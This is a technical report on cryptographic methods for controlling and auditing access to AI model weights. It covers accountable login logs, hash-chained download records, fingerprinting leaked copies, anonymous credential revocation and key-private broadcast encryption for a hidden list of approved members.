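An encrypted name is useful only if nobody can get access without leaving one. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Larch, a system that enforces this for ordinary website logins. The user chooses a log service, which records every login in a form only the user can read. The researchers built Larch to make break-ins easier to assess. For example, after an attacker got into a vendor of the identity company Okta, Okta feared the breach had affected 366 organisations and needed three months to establish that it had affected two.

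Larch splits the secret for each login between the user's device and the log service. For logins with a security key, the device first chooses an encryption key and sends the log service a commitment to it. The log service chooses a secret *x*. For each website, the device chooses a new secret *y* and registers the public key *g*^(*x*+*y*).

To log in, the device hashes the website's name together with a challenge from the website, and encrypts the name. It sends both results to the log service, with a zero-knowledge proof that both were made from the same name and that the device encrypted it with the key it had committed to. The log service checks the proof, stores the encrypted name and contributes its part of a signature on the hash. A thief who controls the device cannot complete the signature without leaving a record that the user can decrypt. Because the log service uses the same *x*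 for every website, it cannot tell whether two logins were to the same website.

Dauterman and colleagues measured logins using a four-core client and an eight-core server. Logging in with a security key took 150 milliseconds and 1.73 MiB of traffic, while a password took 74 milliseconds and 3.25 KiB. One-time codes took the most time and traffic, with 1.23 seconds of preparation, 91 milliseconds for the login and 65.2 MiB of traffic. That traffic would add only about half a second to the terabyte download.

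Larch would need changes before it could control access to weights. Its log service can identify the user but not the website, and each website can recognise a returning account, whereas a host of weights must not be able to recognise the member. A developer could keep using group signatures with the host and split the secret as Larch does. For example, the host and a separate log service could each hold half of the key that decrypts the weights. The log service would release its half only after storing a valid encrypted name, so the host could not secretly give a newcomer a usable copy. If the log service went offline, though, nobody could get the weights. To guard against such outages, Dauterman and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several services.

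When Larch is used with passwords, a thief who logs in once learns the password and can return without leaving another record. A log of weight downloads has a similar limitation, because it shows when a member first obtained the weights but not what copies the member made afterwards.

### Hosts that omit entries

If only the host keeps the log, it might delete an entry to protect a customer or conceal a mistake. Hash chaining makes this detectable because each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or removing entry 41 breaks the link to entry 42. If the host publishes the latest hash every day, it cannot rewrite old entries without contradicting a hash that others have saved. Members and auditors should compare the hashes they receive, in case the host keeps two versions of the log.

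Because chaining does not expose an entry that the host never wrote, the member asks for a receipt, the host's signature on the entry's number and hash, before accepting the file. The member later checks that the entry is in the log. If it is missing, the receipt proves that the host left it out, and the member can send the receipt to the auditor through a relay without giving its name. The member can check without downloading the whole log. If the host hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value, ten hashes (320 bytes) are enough to prove that a log of 1,024 entries contains a given one.

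Receipts work only if the member wants the host to record its download. A member that plans to leak the weights will accept an unrecorded copy, and a dishonest host can provide one. A separate log service or key broker helps, because the auditor can compare the number of keys the service or broker released with the number of entries in the host's log.

### Tracing a leak

Suppose the log is complete and shows that all 100 members downloaded the model. If the weights then appear on a file-sharing network, opening every entry would reveal the access list without identifying the source of the leak.

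*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites leaks of Meta's LLaMA and of a model from the French company Mistral. LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent within days of its release to approved researchers. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of an early-access customer. Building a permission check into the model would not have helped much, because anyone who has the weights and the code can find a simple signature check and delete it (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024, *OML*).

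Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in 1994 to deal with pirate decoders for pay television. In a simple version, the broadcaster splits the key to a programme into 30 parts and encrypts each part under 18 different keys. For each part, every subscriber receives one of the 18 keys, chosen at random. If three subscribers pool their keys to build a pirate decoder, it needs a key for each of the 30 parts, so at least one of the three must have supplied ten or more. An innocent subscriber's keys would match the decoder's for fewer than two parts on average, and the chance of their matching for ten or more is about three in a million.

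This works less well for weights. A broadcaster changes the programme key constantly, so a pirate needs a working decoder. A weights file may be encrypted with a single 32-byte key shared by all members, and a member could pass on that key or the decrypted file without exposing its personal keys. To trace a leaked file, the developer has to give each member different weights.

### Fingerprints in the weights

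To trace a leaked copy, a developer can train each copy to answer certain secret prompts in an unusual way, then put those prompts to a suspicious online service without seeing its weights. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. They skip the most likely next words, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and pick one of the three that follow. They added 24,576 such fingerprints to a Llama model of eight billion parameters without a significant loss in performance. In a test with 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60 per cent survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

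Members that collude are harder to trace than a member that fine-tunes its copy. If every copy has entirely different fingerprints, three members can run each prompt through all three of their copies and suppress any answer on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of copies. With 2,048 fingerprints, and a 24.3 per cent chance of each being in a given copy, three colluders' copies share about 29. The colluders cannot detect these by comparison, because all three copies give the same answer. An innocent member's copy would have only about seven of the 29. In their tests, this method almost always identified a colluder when there were more than about 2,000 fingerprints.

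The number of fingerprints required for the guarantee that Nasery and colleagues prove grows with 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1) for *K* colluders, so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. They consider large coalitions uneconomical, because a service that compares five copies has to run five models. But colluders who average their copies into one file have to run only one.

Liu and colleagues test that attack. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each word fragment to a few specialised parts of the network. They train a set of 64 small modifications once and merge a different selection of 16 into each recipient's copy. A secret prompt then makes the router choose experts that represent the recipient's code. For the two models they timed, training took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, and making each new copy took a few seconds.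 The modified models kept about 97 per cent of the original accuracy on four benchmarks.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98 per cent of the code. After removing the least-used quarter of the experts, they could read only 69 to 77 per cent from the router's choices, but they could still recover all of it by examining the modified weights directly. With 100 recipients, they identified at least one colluder when up to 30 of them averaged their copies. Doubling the code's length raised this limit to 100, but the result for all 100 doesn't test the method, because any recipient it named would be a colluder.

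Other studies also find that fingerprints survive ordinary use better than deliberate attack. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly through fine-tuning. In *FPEdit* (2025), fingerprints became less likely to survive as the researchers blended in more of an unmarked model. A developer can make blending harder by never releasing an unmarked copy. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that nobody had yet systematically studied attacks designed specifically to erase memorised fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues left the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work. The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested had about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the example.

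For now, a fingerprint in a leaked file is good evidence of whose copy it was, but a missing fingerprint proves little. Even a clear fingerprint cannot show whether the holder of that copy leaked the weights or someone stole them.

### Naming a member only if its copy leaks

Fingerprinting ordinarily requires a record of which member received which copy. If the host makes the copies, it has that record, which defeats the purpose of hiding the list from it. Even if the list-keeper makes the copies and gives the host only numbered files, the host can still link two requests for the same file.

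Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner proposed anonymous fingerprinting in 1997 for shops that sell digital goods to anonymous buyers. For weights, a member would register with the list-keeper and receive a certified secret value. The host and the member would then run a joint computation that puts this value into the member's copy. The host can check that the value is certified but sees neither the value nor the finished copy. If the copy leaks, the developer extracts the value, which identifies the member. Honest members stay anonymous because the developer can extract values only from leaked copies. The method also protects members from false accusations. With ordinary fingerprinting, a dishonest developer could leak a member's copy itself and blame the member.

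Running such a computation over a terabyte would take a great deal of computing power. A less demanding method is to prepare two differently marked versions of some blocks of the weights and encrypt each version under its own key. Every member downloads the same file, but the list-keeper gives each one a different selection of keys. Seven blocks would give 128 combinations, enough for 100 members, although resisting collusion would take many more blocks. The host then learns nothing from the file a member requests, but the list-keeper still needs a record of who has which keys. The fingerprints must also be independent from block to block, which those of Liu and colleagues are not, because their modifications overlap in the same layers.

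### Which questions need a name

Without opening anything, an auditor can count the downloads in the log, check each entry's proof that the requester was approved, and use receipts and key counts to look for omissions. If credentials disclose an expiry date or a country, the auditor can check those too. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in the model can warn all 100 approved members without finding out which of them have a copy.

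The auditor can also learn how many different members made the downloads. The openers jointly raise both numbers in every encrypted name to the same secret power before decrypting. Entries from the same member then decrypt to the same value, which no longer matches anything in the table of members.

The openers have to open download 41 to find out who made it, unless the member comes forward. Member 7 can prove the entry is its own by revealing *k* = 3, which lets anyone repeat the encryption and get (8, 3). It cannot prove by itself that it made none of the other downloads, but the openers can compare its number with each entry without learning the other names. The list-keeper needs a name to remove a particular offender, and a law requiring a register of recipients may call for names even when nobody suspects a leak.

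## 1993 to 2026: withdrawing access from a member the host cannot name

Removing a member before its credential expires is called revocation. A list-keeper may have to do this if, for example, an unapproved company buys the member or a thief takes its key. The list-keeper could tell a host that knew its customers which name to refuse, but a host that accepts anonymous credentials cannot recognise any member. The removed member also still holds a valid signature from the list-keeper, so the host needs a way to reject that member's proof while accepting other members' proofs that look just like it.

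*Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) showed that revocation is possible in this setting, because a host can check whether a requester is still eligible without learning who the requester is. This had seemed impossible because the check itself appeared to reveal something about the requester's identity. The paper used an accumulator, a tool that Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare had introduced in 1993. An accumulator is one short value that stands for a whole set. Each member keeps a second value, called a witness, to prove that it belongs to the set.

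### An accumulator worked by hand

Each member has its own prime number. The list-keeper computes the accumulator by raising a public base to all these numbers in turn, modulo the product *n* of two secret primes. Suppose *n* is 253 (11 × 23), the base is 2, and three members have the numbers 3, 7 and 13. The accumulator is 2^(3 × 7 × 13), which leaves a remainder of 52 when divided by 253. Member 7's witness is calculated the same way but without the 7, so it is 2^(3 × 13), which leaves 248. Anyone can check the witness by computing 248^7, which leaves 52. An outsider would need a witness that leaves 52 when raised to some number of its own, and nobody knows how to find one for a large *n* without its secret factors.

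To remove member 13, the list-keeper reverses one of the exponentiations. Because it knows the factors 11 and 23, it can work out that raising to the power 17 undoes raising to the power 13 (13 × 17 is 221, one more than 10 × 22). It computes 52^17, which leaves 35, and publishes 35 as the new accumulator along with the removed number, 13. This takes one exponentiation, no matter how many members remain.

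Member 7's old witness, 248, now fails because 248^7 still leaves 52, not 35. To replace it, the member finds whole numbers *a* and *b* such that 7*a* + 13*b* = 1. Here *a* = 2 and *b* = −1 work, so the new witness is 248^(−1) × 35^2. The inverse of 248 is 101 and 35^2 leaves 213, so the result is 101 × 213, which leaves 8. The new witness passes the check because 8^7 leaves 35.

Member 7 did this without any secret and without contacting the list-keeper. Member 13 can't, because 13*a* + 13*b* is always a multiple of 13 and so never equals 1. An earlier scheme that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya discuss failed here because removed members could update their data just as everyone else could.

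The list-keeper can add a member without changing the accumulator, so existing members don't have to do anything. To admit a member with the number 19, the list-keeper uses the secret factors to find the 19th root of the accumulator's value, 35. The root is 39, which the list-keeper gives to the new member as a witness.

### Keeping the witness hidden

In practice, the modulus is thousands of bits long. The member never shows the host its number or its witness, since either would identify the member on every visit. Each time, the member multiplies the witness by a new random value to disguise it, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows a number and a witness that produce the current accumulator.

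The proof must also tie the accumulator to the credential, or a removed member could combine its own credential with a current member's witness. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 credential, the list-keeper picks a different prime *q* for each member. That prime also goes into the accumulator, and the member proves that the credential and the accumulator contain the same *q* without revealing it. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya report that this roughly doubles the work of proving membership, while one earlier method multiplied it by about 90. Ringers (2023) showed that their accumulators also work with BBS credentials on elliptic curves of ordinary size, because the original limits on the accumulated numbers were stricter than necessary.

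The numbers of past and present members can all be public without exposing anyone's requests, since each proof hides which number the member used, even from someone with greater computing power. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and make a witness for a removed member, but it could not use the accumulator part of an old proof to find out who had made it. Developers would therefore need to replace the accumulator before such computers exist, but would not have to worry about proofs already in the host's log. *Lattice-Based Accumulator and Application to Anonymous Credential Revocation* (Youdom Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen, 2025) describes a replacement that is built on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, and designed to work with an existing post-quantum credential system.

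Members have to check which accumulator they are using. A dishonest list-keeper working with the host could publish an accumulator that contains only member 7, so any request that succeeded against it would have to come from member 7. To prevent this, the list-keeper can sign and date each accumulator and publish it where all members can see it, and members can refuse to prove anything against a different one.

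### Expiring credentials and blocklists

The list-keeper can avoid most of this machinery by issuing credentials that expire quickly and not renewing those of removed members. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya object that daily certificates take a lot of work to issue and send. That matters for a large system, but a BBS signature is 80 bytes, so the signatures for a year of daily credentials for 100 members total under three megabytes. Their other objection, that the list-keeper cannot revoke access at an arbitrary time, is more serious. With weekly credentials, a removed member keeps its access for three and a half days on average.

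In an emergency, the list-keeper can retire its signing key and issue new credentials to the remaining 99 members. The messaging service Signal blocks unwanted senders in a similar way. *Orca*, by Tyagi, Len and colleagues, explains that a user's contacts share an access key that lets them send messages without identifying themselves to Signal's servers. A user who blocks a contact changes the key and sends the new one to the others. The servers can see who receives it, so the anonymity set starts again from zero and grows as contacts receive the key. A host that could watch the list-keeper reissue credentials could narrow down who was making a request in the same way. The list-keeper should therefore deliver the credentials out of the host's sight, and the host should accept no requests until every remaining member has one.

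With Chaum's blindly signed tokens, the only way to withdraw a member's access is to retire the signing key, because the list-keeper cannot tell the host which unused token belongs to that member.

In 2004, Dan Boneh and Hovav Shacham described verifier-local revocation, which requires nothing of the remaining members. For each removed member, the list-keeper sends the host that member's revocation token. Every request contains two numbers, *M*^*a* and *τ* × *N*^*a*, where *τ* is the requester's token, *M* and *N* are public, and *a* is a random number the requester picks anew each time. The host cannot extract *τ* from these, but it can divide the second number by each revocation token it holds and use a pairing to check whether the result has the same exponent as the first number. If it does, the removed member with that token made the request.

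Tyagi and colleagues built this into Orca, a system that lets users of a messaging service block senders whom the service cannot identify. With 100 entries on the blocklist, the server took about 200 milliseconds to check a sender's signature and issue ten one-time tokens. A phone took about 150 milliseconds to make the signature, and the list occupied about 10 kilobytes. These times are negligible next to a download of more than two hours. However, Orca makes signatures faster by having the server check them with the same secret key that admits members. A host of weights must not have that key, because it could then admit anyone, so it would need a slower version whose signatures can be checked without a secret key.

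Anonymous blocklists let the host refuse the member who made an earlier request without learning who it is. In BLAC, a system from 2007, each request leaves a ticket made from the member's secret key and a new base. In arithmetic modulo 23, a member with the key 7 and the base 3 leaves the ticket 3^7 = 2. If the host puts this ticket on its blocklist, every later requester must prove in zero knowledge that raising 3 to its own key does not give 2. A member with the key 5 gets 13 and passes, but the blocked member cannot give the proof.

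A developer could use such a blocklist to shut out whoever made a suspicious download, without asking anyone to open the log. But honest members have to give a proof about every ticket on the list, so a longer list makes more work for them. The host should also need the list-keeper's signature to add a ticket, because otherwise it could block approved members at will.

In *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, Palakodety (2025) proposes publishing two hash trees, one of approved commitments and one of revoked commitments. The requester proves in zero knowledge that its hidden commitment is in the allow tree and that the place reserved for it in the block tree is empty. The host needs only the value at the top of each tree, typically 64 bytes in total. The requester needs the hashes that connect its commitment to the top, but asking for only those would reveal who it is. If there are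 100 members, it can instead fetch all the commitments, which take up about three kilobytes. Palakodety presents the design to show plausibility and warns that the proofs require substantial computation by the user.

| Method | Work for a member | Work for the host at each request | Delay | What the host learns from a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Collects a new credential each period | Checks the expiry date | Up to one period | Nothing directly |
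| Accumulator | Updates its witness after each removal | Checks one proof | Until the host fetches the new accumulator | When it happened, and how many left |
| Verifier-local revocation | None | Runs one test per removed member | Until the token arrives | The same, and which stored requests the member made |
| Anonymous blocklist | Gives one proof per blocked ticket | Checks one proof per blocked ticket | None once the ticket is on the list | That the maker of one known request has lost access |
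| Allow and block trees | Fetches the new hashes and makes a longer proof | Checks one proof | Until the host fetches the new values | When it happened, and how many left if the trees are public |

For a list of 100 members, short-lived credentials are probably the best choice if members already return every week for a decryption key. An accumulator is worth the extra work if a removal has to take effect within the hour.

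### Why updates grow with the number of removals

A member that was offline during ten removals can multiply the ten removed numbers together and update its witness once. This takes fewer steps but almost as much computation, because the combined number is ten times as long. The problem is worse in large systems. *A Practical Implementation of ALLOSAUR Revocation That Might Be Privacy Preserving* says that a phone holding credentials from systems with millions of users could take anywhere from many seconds to minutes to catch up on a long list of revocations.

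Philippe Camacho and Alejandro Hevia proved that the batch update researchers had hoped for, one message of fixed size that would repair any remaining member's witness after any number of removals, cannot exist. If ten of 100 members leave and somebody applies the update to all 100 old witnesses, only those of the 90 remaining members will work again, so the update must contain enough information to identify the ten who left. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten members from 100, so the update needs at least 44 bits. For 10,000 removals from a million members, it needs about 10 kilobytes.

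The result rules out a single short update that works for every member, but the list-keeper can still send each member a separate new witness, which is easy with 100 members. The proof also shows that anyone who holds all the old witnesses can learn from an update who has been removed. The host holds none of those witnesses, so the proof does not rule out hiding the removed members' identities from it.

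Later designs therefore try to get close to the limit or to move the work of computing new witnesses elsewhere. *Accumulators with Applications to Anonymity-Preserving Revocation* (Baldimtsi, Camenisch and colleagues, 2017) presents an RSA accumulator whose communication it describes as optimal. With some accumulators, a server can compute the new witnesses without a secret key, but a member that requests its own witness reveals which member it is.

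ALLOSAUR deals with this by splitting the member's request among several servers. Suppose member 13 has left and member 7 needs the difference between the two numbers to update its witness, as it would with a pairing-based accumulator. Member 7 hides its number in the line 7 + 4*z*. It sends one server the value at *z* = 1, which is 11, and another the value at *z* = 2, which is 15. Each server computes 13 minus the value it received, so they return 2 and −2. The member draws the line through these results and reads off its value at *z* = 0, which is 6, or 13 − 7. In a real system, the arithmetic is modular and the slope is random, so neither server can work out the member's number unless the two share what they received.

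A programme with 100 members does not need this. Each member can download the complete list of removed numbers, which is a few kilobytes at most, and update its own witness. Members should fetch the whole list every time, because requesting only the removals since their last update would reveal how long they had been away.

### What a removal reveals

If the list-keeper publishes a new accumulator only when somebody leaves, the host can count and date the departures. If the accumulator changes the day after newspapers report that a foreign company has bought a laboratory, the host can guess that the laboratory was on the list and has just come off it.

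Verifier-local revocation also lets the host link a removed member's past requests. Suppose a host has stored a year of weekly key requests from 100 members, 5,200 in all. When it receives a removed member's token, it can test the token against every stored request. At the speed that Tyagi and colleagues measured, this would take about ten seconds and reveal the 52 requests that came from that member. If one of those came from a recognisable network address, the host could identify the member behind all 52. The remedy is to derive a different token for each month and give the host only the tokens for the months after the removal. The list-keeper then has to send a new token for every removed member each month.

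One-time tokens can leak information in a similar way. In Orca, when a user blocks a sender, the service receives the sender's unused tokens so that it can refuse them. It therefore learns how many the sender had left.

With an accumulator, the list-keeper can hide when members leave by publishing updates on a fixed schedule, for example every Monday. Each update must look the same whether or not anyone has left, which requires dummy entries. Suppose the list-keeper removes exactly two numbers every week. If one member has left, it removes that member's number and one random prime that belongs to nobody. The list-keeper knows the factors of *n*, so it can take any root of the accumulator and does not have to prepare the dummies in advance. The remaining members update their witnesses in the usual way and cannot tell dummies from former members. The host sees 104 removals a year, but the true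 number could be anywhere from zero to 104.

If three members leave in one week, the list-keeper has to delay one removal until the next Monday or break the pattern. It faces the same choice if it must remove a member on a Tuesday. Daily updates with one removal each would shorten the wait to 24 hours at most and need up to 365 dummies a year, which is still very little data. A list-keeper that discovers a theft should probably act at once and accept that the host will notice.

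*Oblivious Accumulators*, by Baldimtsi, Karantaidou and Raghuraman, describes a system that also hides whether an update added or removed a member, so an observer cannot work out the size of the list. Adding a member fills a position that a hash function computes from the member's value and a secret random number. Removing the member fills another position, which a different hash function computes from the same two inputs. Both look like insertions at random positions. A member proves that it belongs by showing that the first position is full and the second is empty.

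A host that saw those positions could recognise the member on its next visit, so a member seeking access to weights would have to prove all this in zero knowledge. The list-keeper would also have to keep each member's random number to remove that member, whereas Baldimtsi and colleagues designed their system for settings with no central manager. They prove that their updates are about as small in total as this degree of secrecy allows. For a private list with one list-keeper, a fixed schedule and dummy removals provide much of the same protection with simpler tools.

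None of these measures hides a change in the number of requests. If the host receives 100 key requests every week until June and 99 afterwards, it can infer that one member has left or stopped using the model. To hide the drop, the list-keeper could make the missing request itself, through the same relay as the members, and discard the key.

### Whether the weights can be recalled

All these methods make the host refuse a request. How much that achieves depends on what the member already has.

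Revocation cannot take back plain weights that a member has already downloaded. It stops the member from downloading the weights for the first time or getting later versions of the model. The developer can demand that the member delete its copy, but has no technical way to confirm that the member kept no others. In the example, if all 100 members download the file in the first week, even the best revocation system protects only future models after that.

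A member may also be removed during a two-hour download. The host cannot tell which current download belongs to the removed member, so it would have to interrupt all of them and ask each requester for a new proof against the new accumulator. This takes each honest member about a second, and the host can do it automatically whenever the accumulator changes. However, the removed member will keep whatever it has already received, which may be most of the file.

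Keys that expire weekly do not withdraw access from a member who has saved the decrypted weights. They work only if the decrypted weights stay in hardware that the member does not control, such as an enclave. The program in the enclave then has to stop when the permission ends, and it should not rely on the computer's clock, which the member could set back. One solution is to let the program process a fixed number of inputs per key and to require a new key after a restart.

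An operator that keeps the weights can stop a member's use at once, and the shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed that it can also stop everyone's. Removing a single anonymous member is harder because, as with downloads in progress, the operator does not know which open session to close. It can require a new proof from every session when the accumulator changes. With 100 members and ten sessions a day each, the extra computing would be trivial. The removed member keeps the outputs it has already received but cannot use the model again.

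### Requiring permission for every use

Cheng and colleagues propose a type of model, called OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), that members could store and run on their own computers. Every input would need the developer's permission, so the developer could still end a member's access.

The member computes a short commitment to each input and sends it to the owner, who returns a signed permission. The model gives a good answer only if it receives a permission that matches the input. To remove a member, the owner stops signing permissions for it, and the copy on the member's computer becomes useless from the next input.

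The owner does not see the input, but it learns when and how often each member uses the model. If another company ran the signing service, the list would have to be hidden from that company, as it would from an outside key broker. Since a permission is a signature, the service could sign blind after checking an anonymous credential, so the methods for hiding the list would fit an OML model well.

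The check is hard to enforce because a user can delete it if it is separate from the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore require it to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training the model again. They show that this could work in principle with indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical way of scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from its code. Nobody can yet apply it to a program anywhere near the size of a language model.

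Existing forms of obfuscation add almost no computing time, but they have not been proven secure, and a determined user may be able to undo them. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, has been proven secure under standard assumptions. The user runs an encrypted model and gets an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. But the calculation takes roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. In the basic version, the owner could also read every answer it decrypts, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model privately.

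Even a perfect check would not fully protect the model, because a member can train a copy on the answers it receives while still approved. Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is secure against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. They also estimate that the number of permitted answers needed to imitate a model rises with the model's complexity and with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many permissions it signs for each member, as does the operator of a hosted model.

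An enclave is the most promising option. The program inside it checks the permission, and the weights stay encrypted everywhere else. But this is the same arrangement as a time-limited key in controlled hardware. It works because the user has no readable copy of the model, so it fails if the user can break into the enclave.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, detects and penalises unauthorised use but does not prevent it. Companies that run the model agree to obtain permission for every input and put down a deposit, which they forfeit if caught breaking the agreement. The model contains secret fingerprints, so inspectors can send secret prompts to the companies' public services and check whether each recognisable answer has a matching permission in the records. If a company skips permission for 5 per cent of its inputs, each inspection has a 5 per cent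 chance of catching it, and 60 inspections together have a chance of about 95 per cent.

This may deter a business that sells access to the model, because it has to accept prompts from strangers. A removed member that runs its copy on a private computer never receives an inspector's prompt. The developer could keep that member's deposit anyway, but would need to know that it was still using the model.

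## 2001 to 2012: encrypting the weights to a hidden list of recipients

The list-keeper can encrypt the weights so that only approved members can read them. The host can then give the file to anyone who asks, without holding a list or checking credentials. Nobody has to run a key broker either, because the keys come with the file. Cryptographers developed this method for shared file systems and pay television. This report applies it to weights and does not describe a documented deployment.

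The list-keeper encrypts the terabyte of weights once, under a random 32-byte file key. It then encrypts the file key separately with each member's public key and attaches the 100 results to the file in slots, which are in random order and carry no names. A member tries its private key on each slot until one opens, then uses the file key inside to decrypt the weights.

With elliptic-curve encryption, a slot takes up about 80 bytes: 32 for a random value the recipient needs, 32 for the encrypted file key and 16 for a value the recipient uses to check that the slot has opened correctly. One hundred slots take up 8 kilobytes and add less than a ten-thousandth of a second to the download.

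### Key privacy

Even with the names left out, an encrypted key can identify a member by showing whose public key made it. Bellare, Boldyreva and colleagues (2001) studied encryption that prevents this, and called the property key privacy. Someone who knows two public keys and sees a message encrypted with one of them should be unable to tell which key was used. Ordinary secrecy does not guarantee key privacy because, as they pointed out, a scheme could hide every message and still include the recipient's public key in the ciphertext, the encrypted form of the message.

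ElGamal encryption is key-private if everyone uses the same modulus and the same *g*. Take arithmetic modulo 23 with *g* = 2 again. Laboratory A has the private key 3 and the public key 2^3 = 8. Laboratory B has the private key 5 and the public key 2^5 = 9. To encrypt the file key 6 for A, the list-keeper picks the random number 2 and computes 2^2 = 4 and 6 × 8^2 = 16, so the slot contains (4, 16). A computes 4^3 = 18 and divides 16 by 18, which gives 6. If B tries the slot, it computes 4^5 = 12, divides 16 by 12 and gets 9, which fails the check. The host sees only (4, 16), which could also be the file key 9 encrypted for B.

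*A sufficient condition for key-privacy* (Halevi, 2005) shows that a scheme that keeps messages secret is also key-private if encrypting a random message produces the same distribution of ciphertexts under every public key. ElGamal meets this condition because encrypting a random message always produces a pair of random numbers.

Standard RSA encryption fails to hide the recipient. An RSA ciphertext is a number smaller than the recipient's modulus, so if A's modulus is 55 and B's is 253, a ciphertext of 200 cannot be for A. Real moduli are closer in size, but every new version of the model gives the host another ciphertext to compare. Suppose a file has a single recipient, either A or B, and A's modulus is two-thirds the size of B's. If the recipient is B, a third of the ciphertexts will be too large for A, and the host has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these in ten versions.

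*Privacy in encrypted content distribution using private broadcast encryption* (Barth, Boneh and Waters, 2006) reported such leaks in software already in use. GPG, a program for encrypting email and files, labelled each encrypted key with a hash of the recipient's public key. Anyone could look up the label on a public server to find the recipient's name and email address, even if the recipient was blind-copied. Users could turn the labels off, but GPG also generated each ElGamal key with its own random prime, so the size of the numbers in a ciphertext could rule out some recipients. The remedy was to use one standard prime for everyone. A list-keeper should similarly require all members to use the same type and length of key.

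If members cannot agree on one type of key, a more elaborate format can accommodate several. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) describes *padded uniform random blobs*, or PURBs, which contain no readable markers but which recipients with different types of key can still decrypt efficiently. The format also disguises the file's length by padding it by at most 12 per cent, and less for large files. A host that already knows which model it is storing learns little from the length, so a developer could omit the padding.

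### An attack by another member

Barth and colleagues also found that one recipient could identify the others even if the encryption was key-private. Suppose member 12 wants to know whether a certain university is on the access list. Member 12 has the file key, so it can replace the weights with its own file, encrypted under the same key, and leave the slots unchanged. It sends the result to the university as a corrected version of the model. The university can open this file only if one of the slots is its own. If the file contains instructions to register at a particular web address, a visit to that address shows that the university is a member.

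Member 12 can try this on every organisation it suspects. The host does not have the file key, so it can do this only with a member's help.

To prevent the attack, the sender creates a new pair of signing keys for each file. It puts the public key in every slot, next to the file key, and uses the private key to sign the slots and the encrypted weights together. The university's software opens its slot, takes out the public key and checks the signature. Member 12 cannot sign the altered file, so the check fails and the software reports the same error it gives when no slot opens. Member 12 could encrypt a new file with the university's public key, but the university could open that file whether or not it was on the list.

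The defence also requires encryption that member 12 cannot tamper with. Otherwise, member 12 could replace the signing key in the university's slot. Plain ElGamal does not meet this requirement, but the related Cramer–Shoup scheme does, and Bellare and colleagues proved it key-private against this stronger attacker.

Barth and colleagues warn that the time taken to reject a file could still reveal a member. The size of the weights makes this worse, because checking the signature means hashing the whole terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. If the university reports an error after one second, no slot opened, but if it takes 17 minutes, it is probably on the list. *Anonymous Broadcast Encryption* (Libert, Paterson and Quaglia, 2012) analyses a version that avoids most of this difference by putting the public signing key outside the slots as well as inside them, so that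 everyone can check the signature before trying to open anything.

Barth and colleagues had assumed that an attacker decides which recipients to break into before seeing any public keys. Libert and colleagues proved that the method also withstands an attacker who breaks into one recipient and uses what it finds to choose the next.

Both papers offer ways for recipients to find their slots faster. In the small example, the sender could publish 2^*r* for a random *r* and label laboratory A's slot with a hash of 8^*r*. A can calculate the same label by hashing (2^*r*)^3, but the host cannot. Without labels, a member tries half the slots on average. For a list of 100, that is 50 attempts, which take five milliseconds at a tenth of a millisecond each, so a list of that size does not need labels.

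### Hiding the number of members

The host can count the slots, so the list-keeper can hide the number of members by adding dummy slots that nobody can use. If every version of the model has 256 slots, the host learns only that there are at most 256 members. If the list-keeper also remakes and reshuffles all the slots for each version, the host cannot tell whether the number of members has risen or fallen. Reusing old slots would let the host see which ones had gone.

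The list-keeper also has to consider how long the encryption will last, because anyone can save a copy of the file. Someone with a large quantum computer could one day break elliptic-curve encryption and recover the weights. They could also identify the members by recovering the random number used for each slot and testing it with every known public key. ML-KEM-768, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, needs about 1,136 bytes per slot, or 291 kilobytes for 256 slots. A list-keeper adopting ML-KEM-768 should confirm that its version is key-private.

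Libert and colleagues describe another arrangement that does not require key privacy. The sender makes a slot for every organisation that might be a recipient, in a fixed public order. Approved organisations' slots contain the file key, and the others contain a blank message. Ordinary encryption hides the contents, so each organisation can open only its own slot and the host cannot tell how many were approved. But organisations must publish their keys in advance, and anyone who sees the directory knows that an organisation missing from it is not a recipient.

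| Slots | Elliptic-curve encryption | ML-KEM-768 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 8 kB | 114 kB |
| 256, including dummies | 20 kB | 291 kB |
| 10,000 possible recipients | 800 kB | 11.4 MB |

Even the largest of these would add only about a tenth of a second to a download of more than two hours.

### Must the slots take up so much space?

Size matters more to broadcasters with millions of subscribers. Boneh, Gentry and Waters, in *Collusion Resistant Broadcast Encryption With Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys*, described a system that needs only two mathematical values, however many recipients there are. But recipients in such systems have to know who the other recipients are to decrypt, so the sender normally has to send the list too. Libert and colleagues point out that this list needs at least one bit for each possible recipient if the sender can choose any combination of them.

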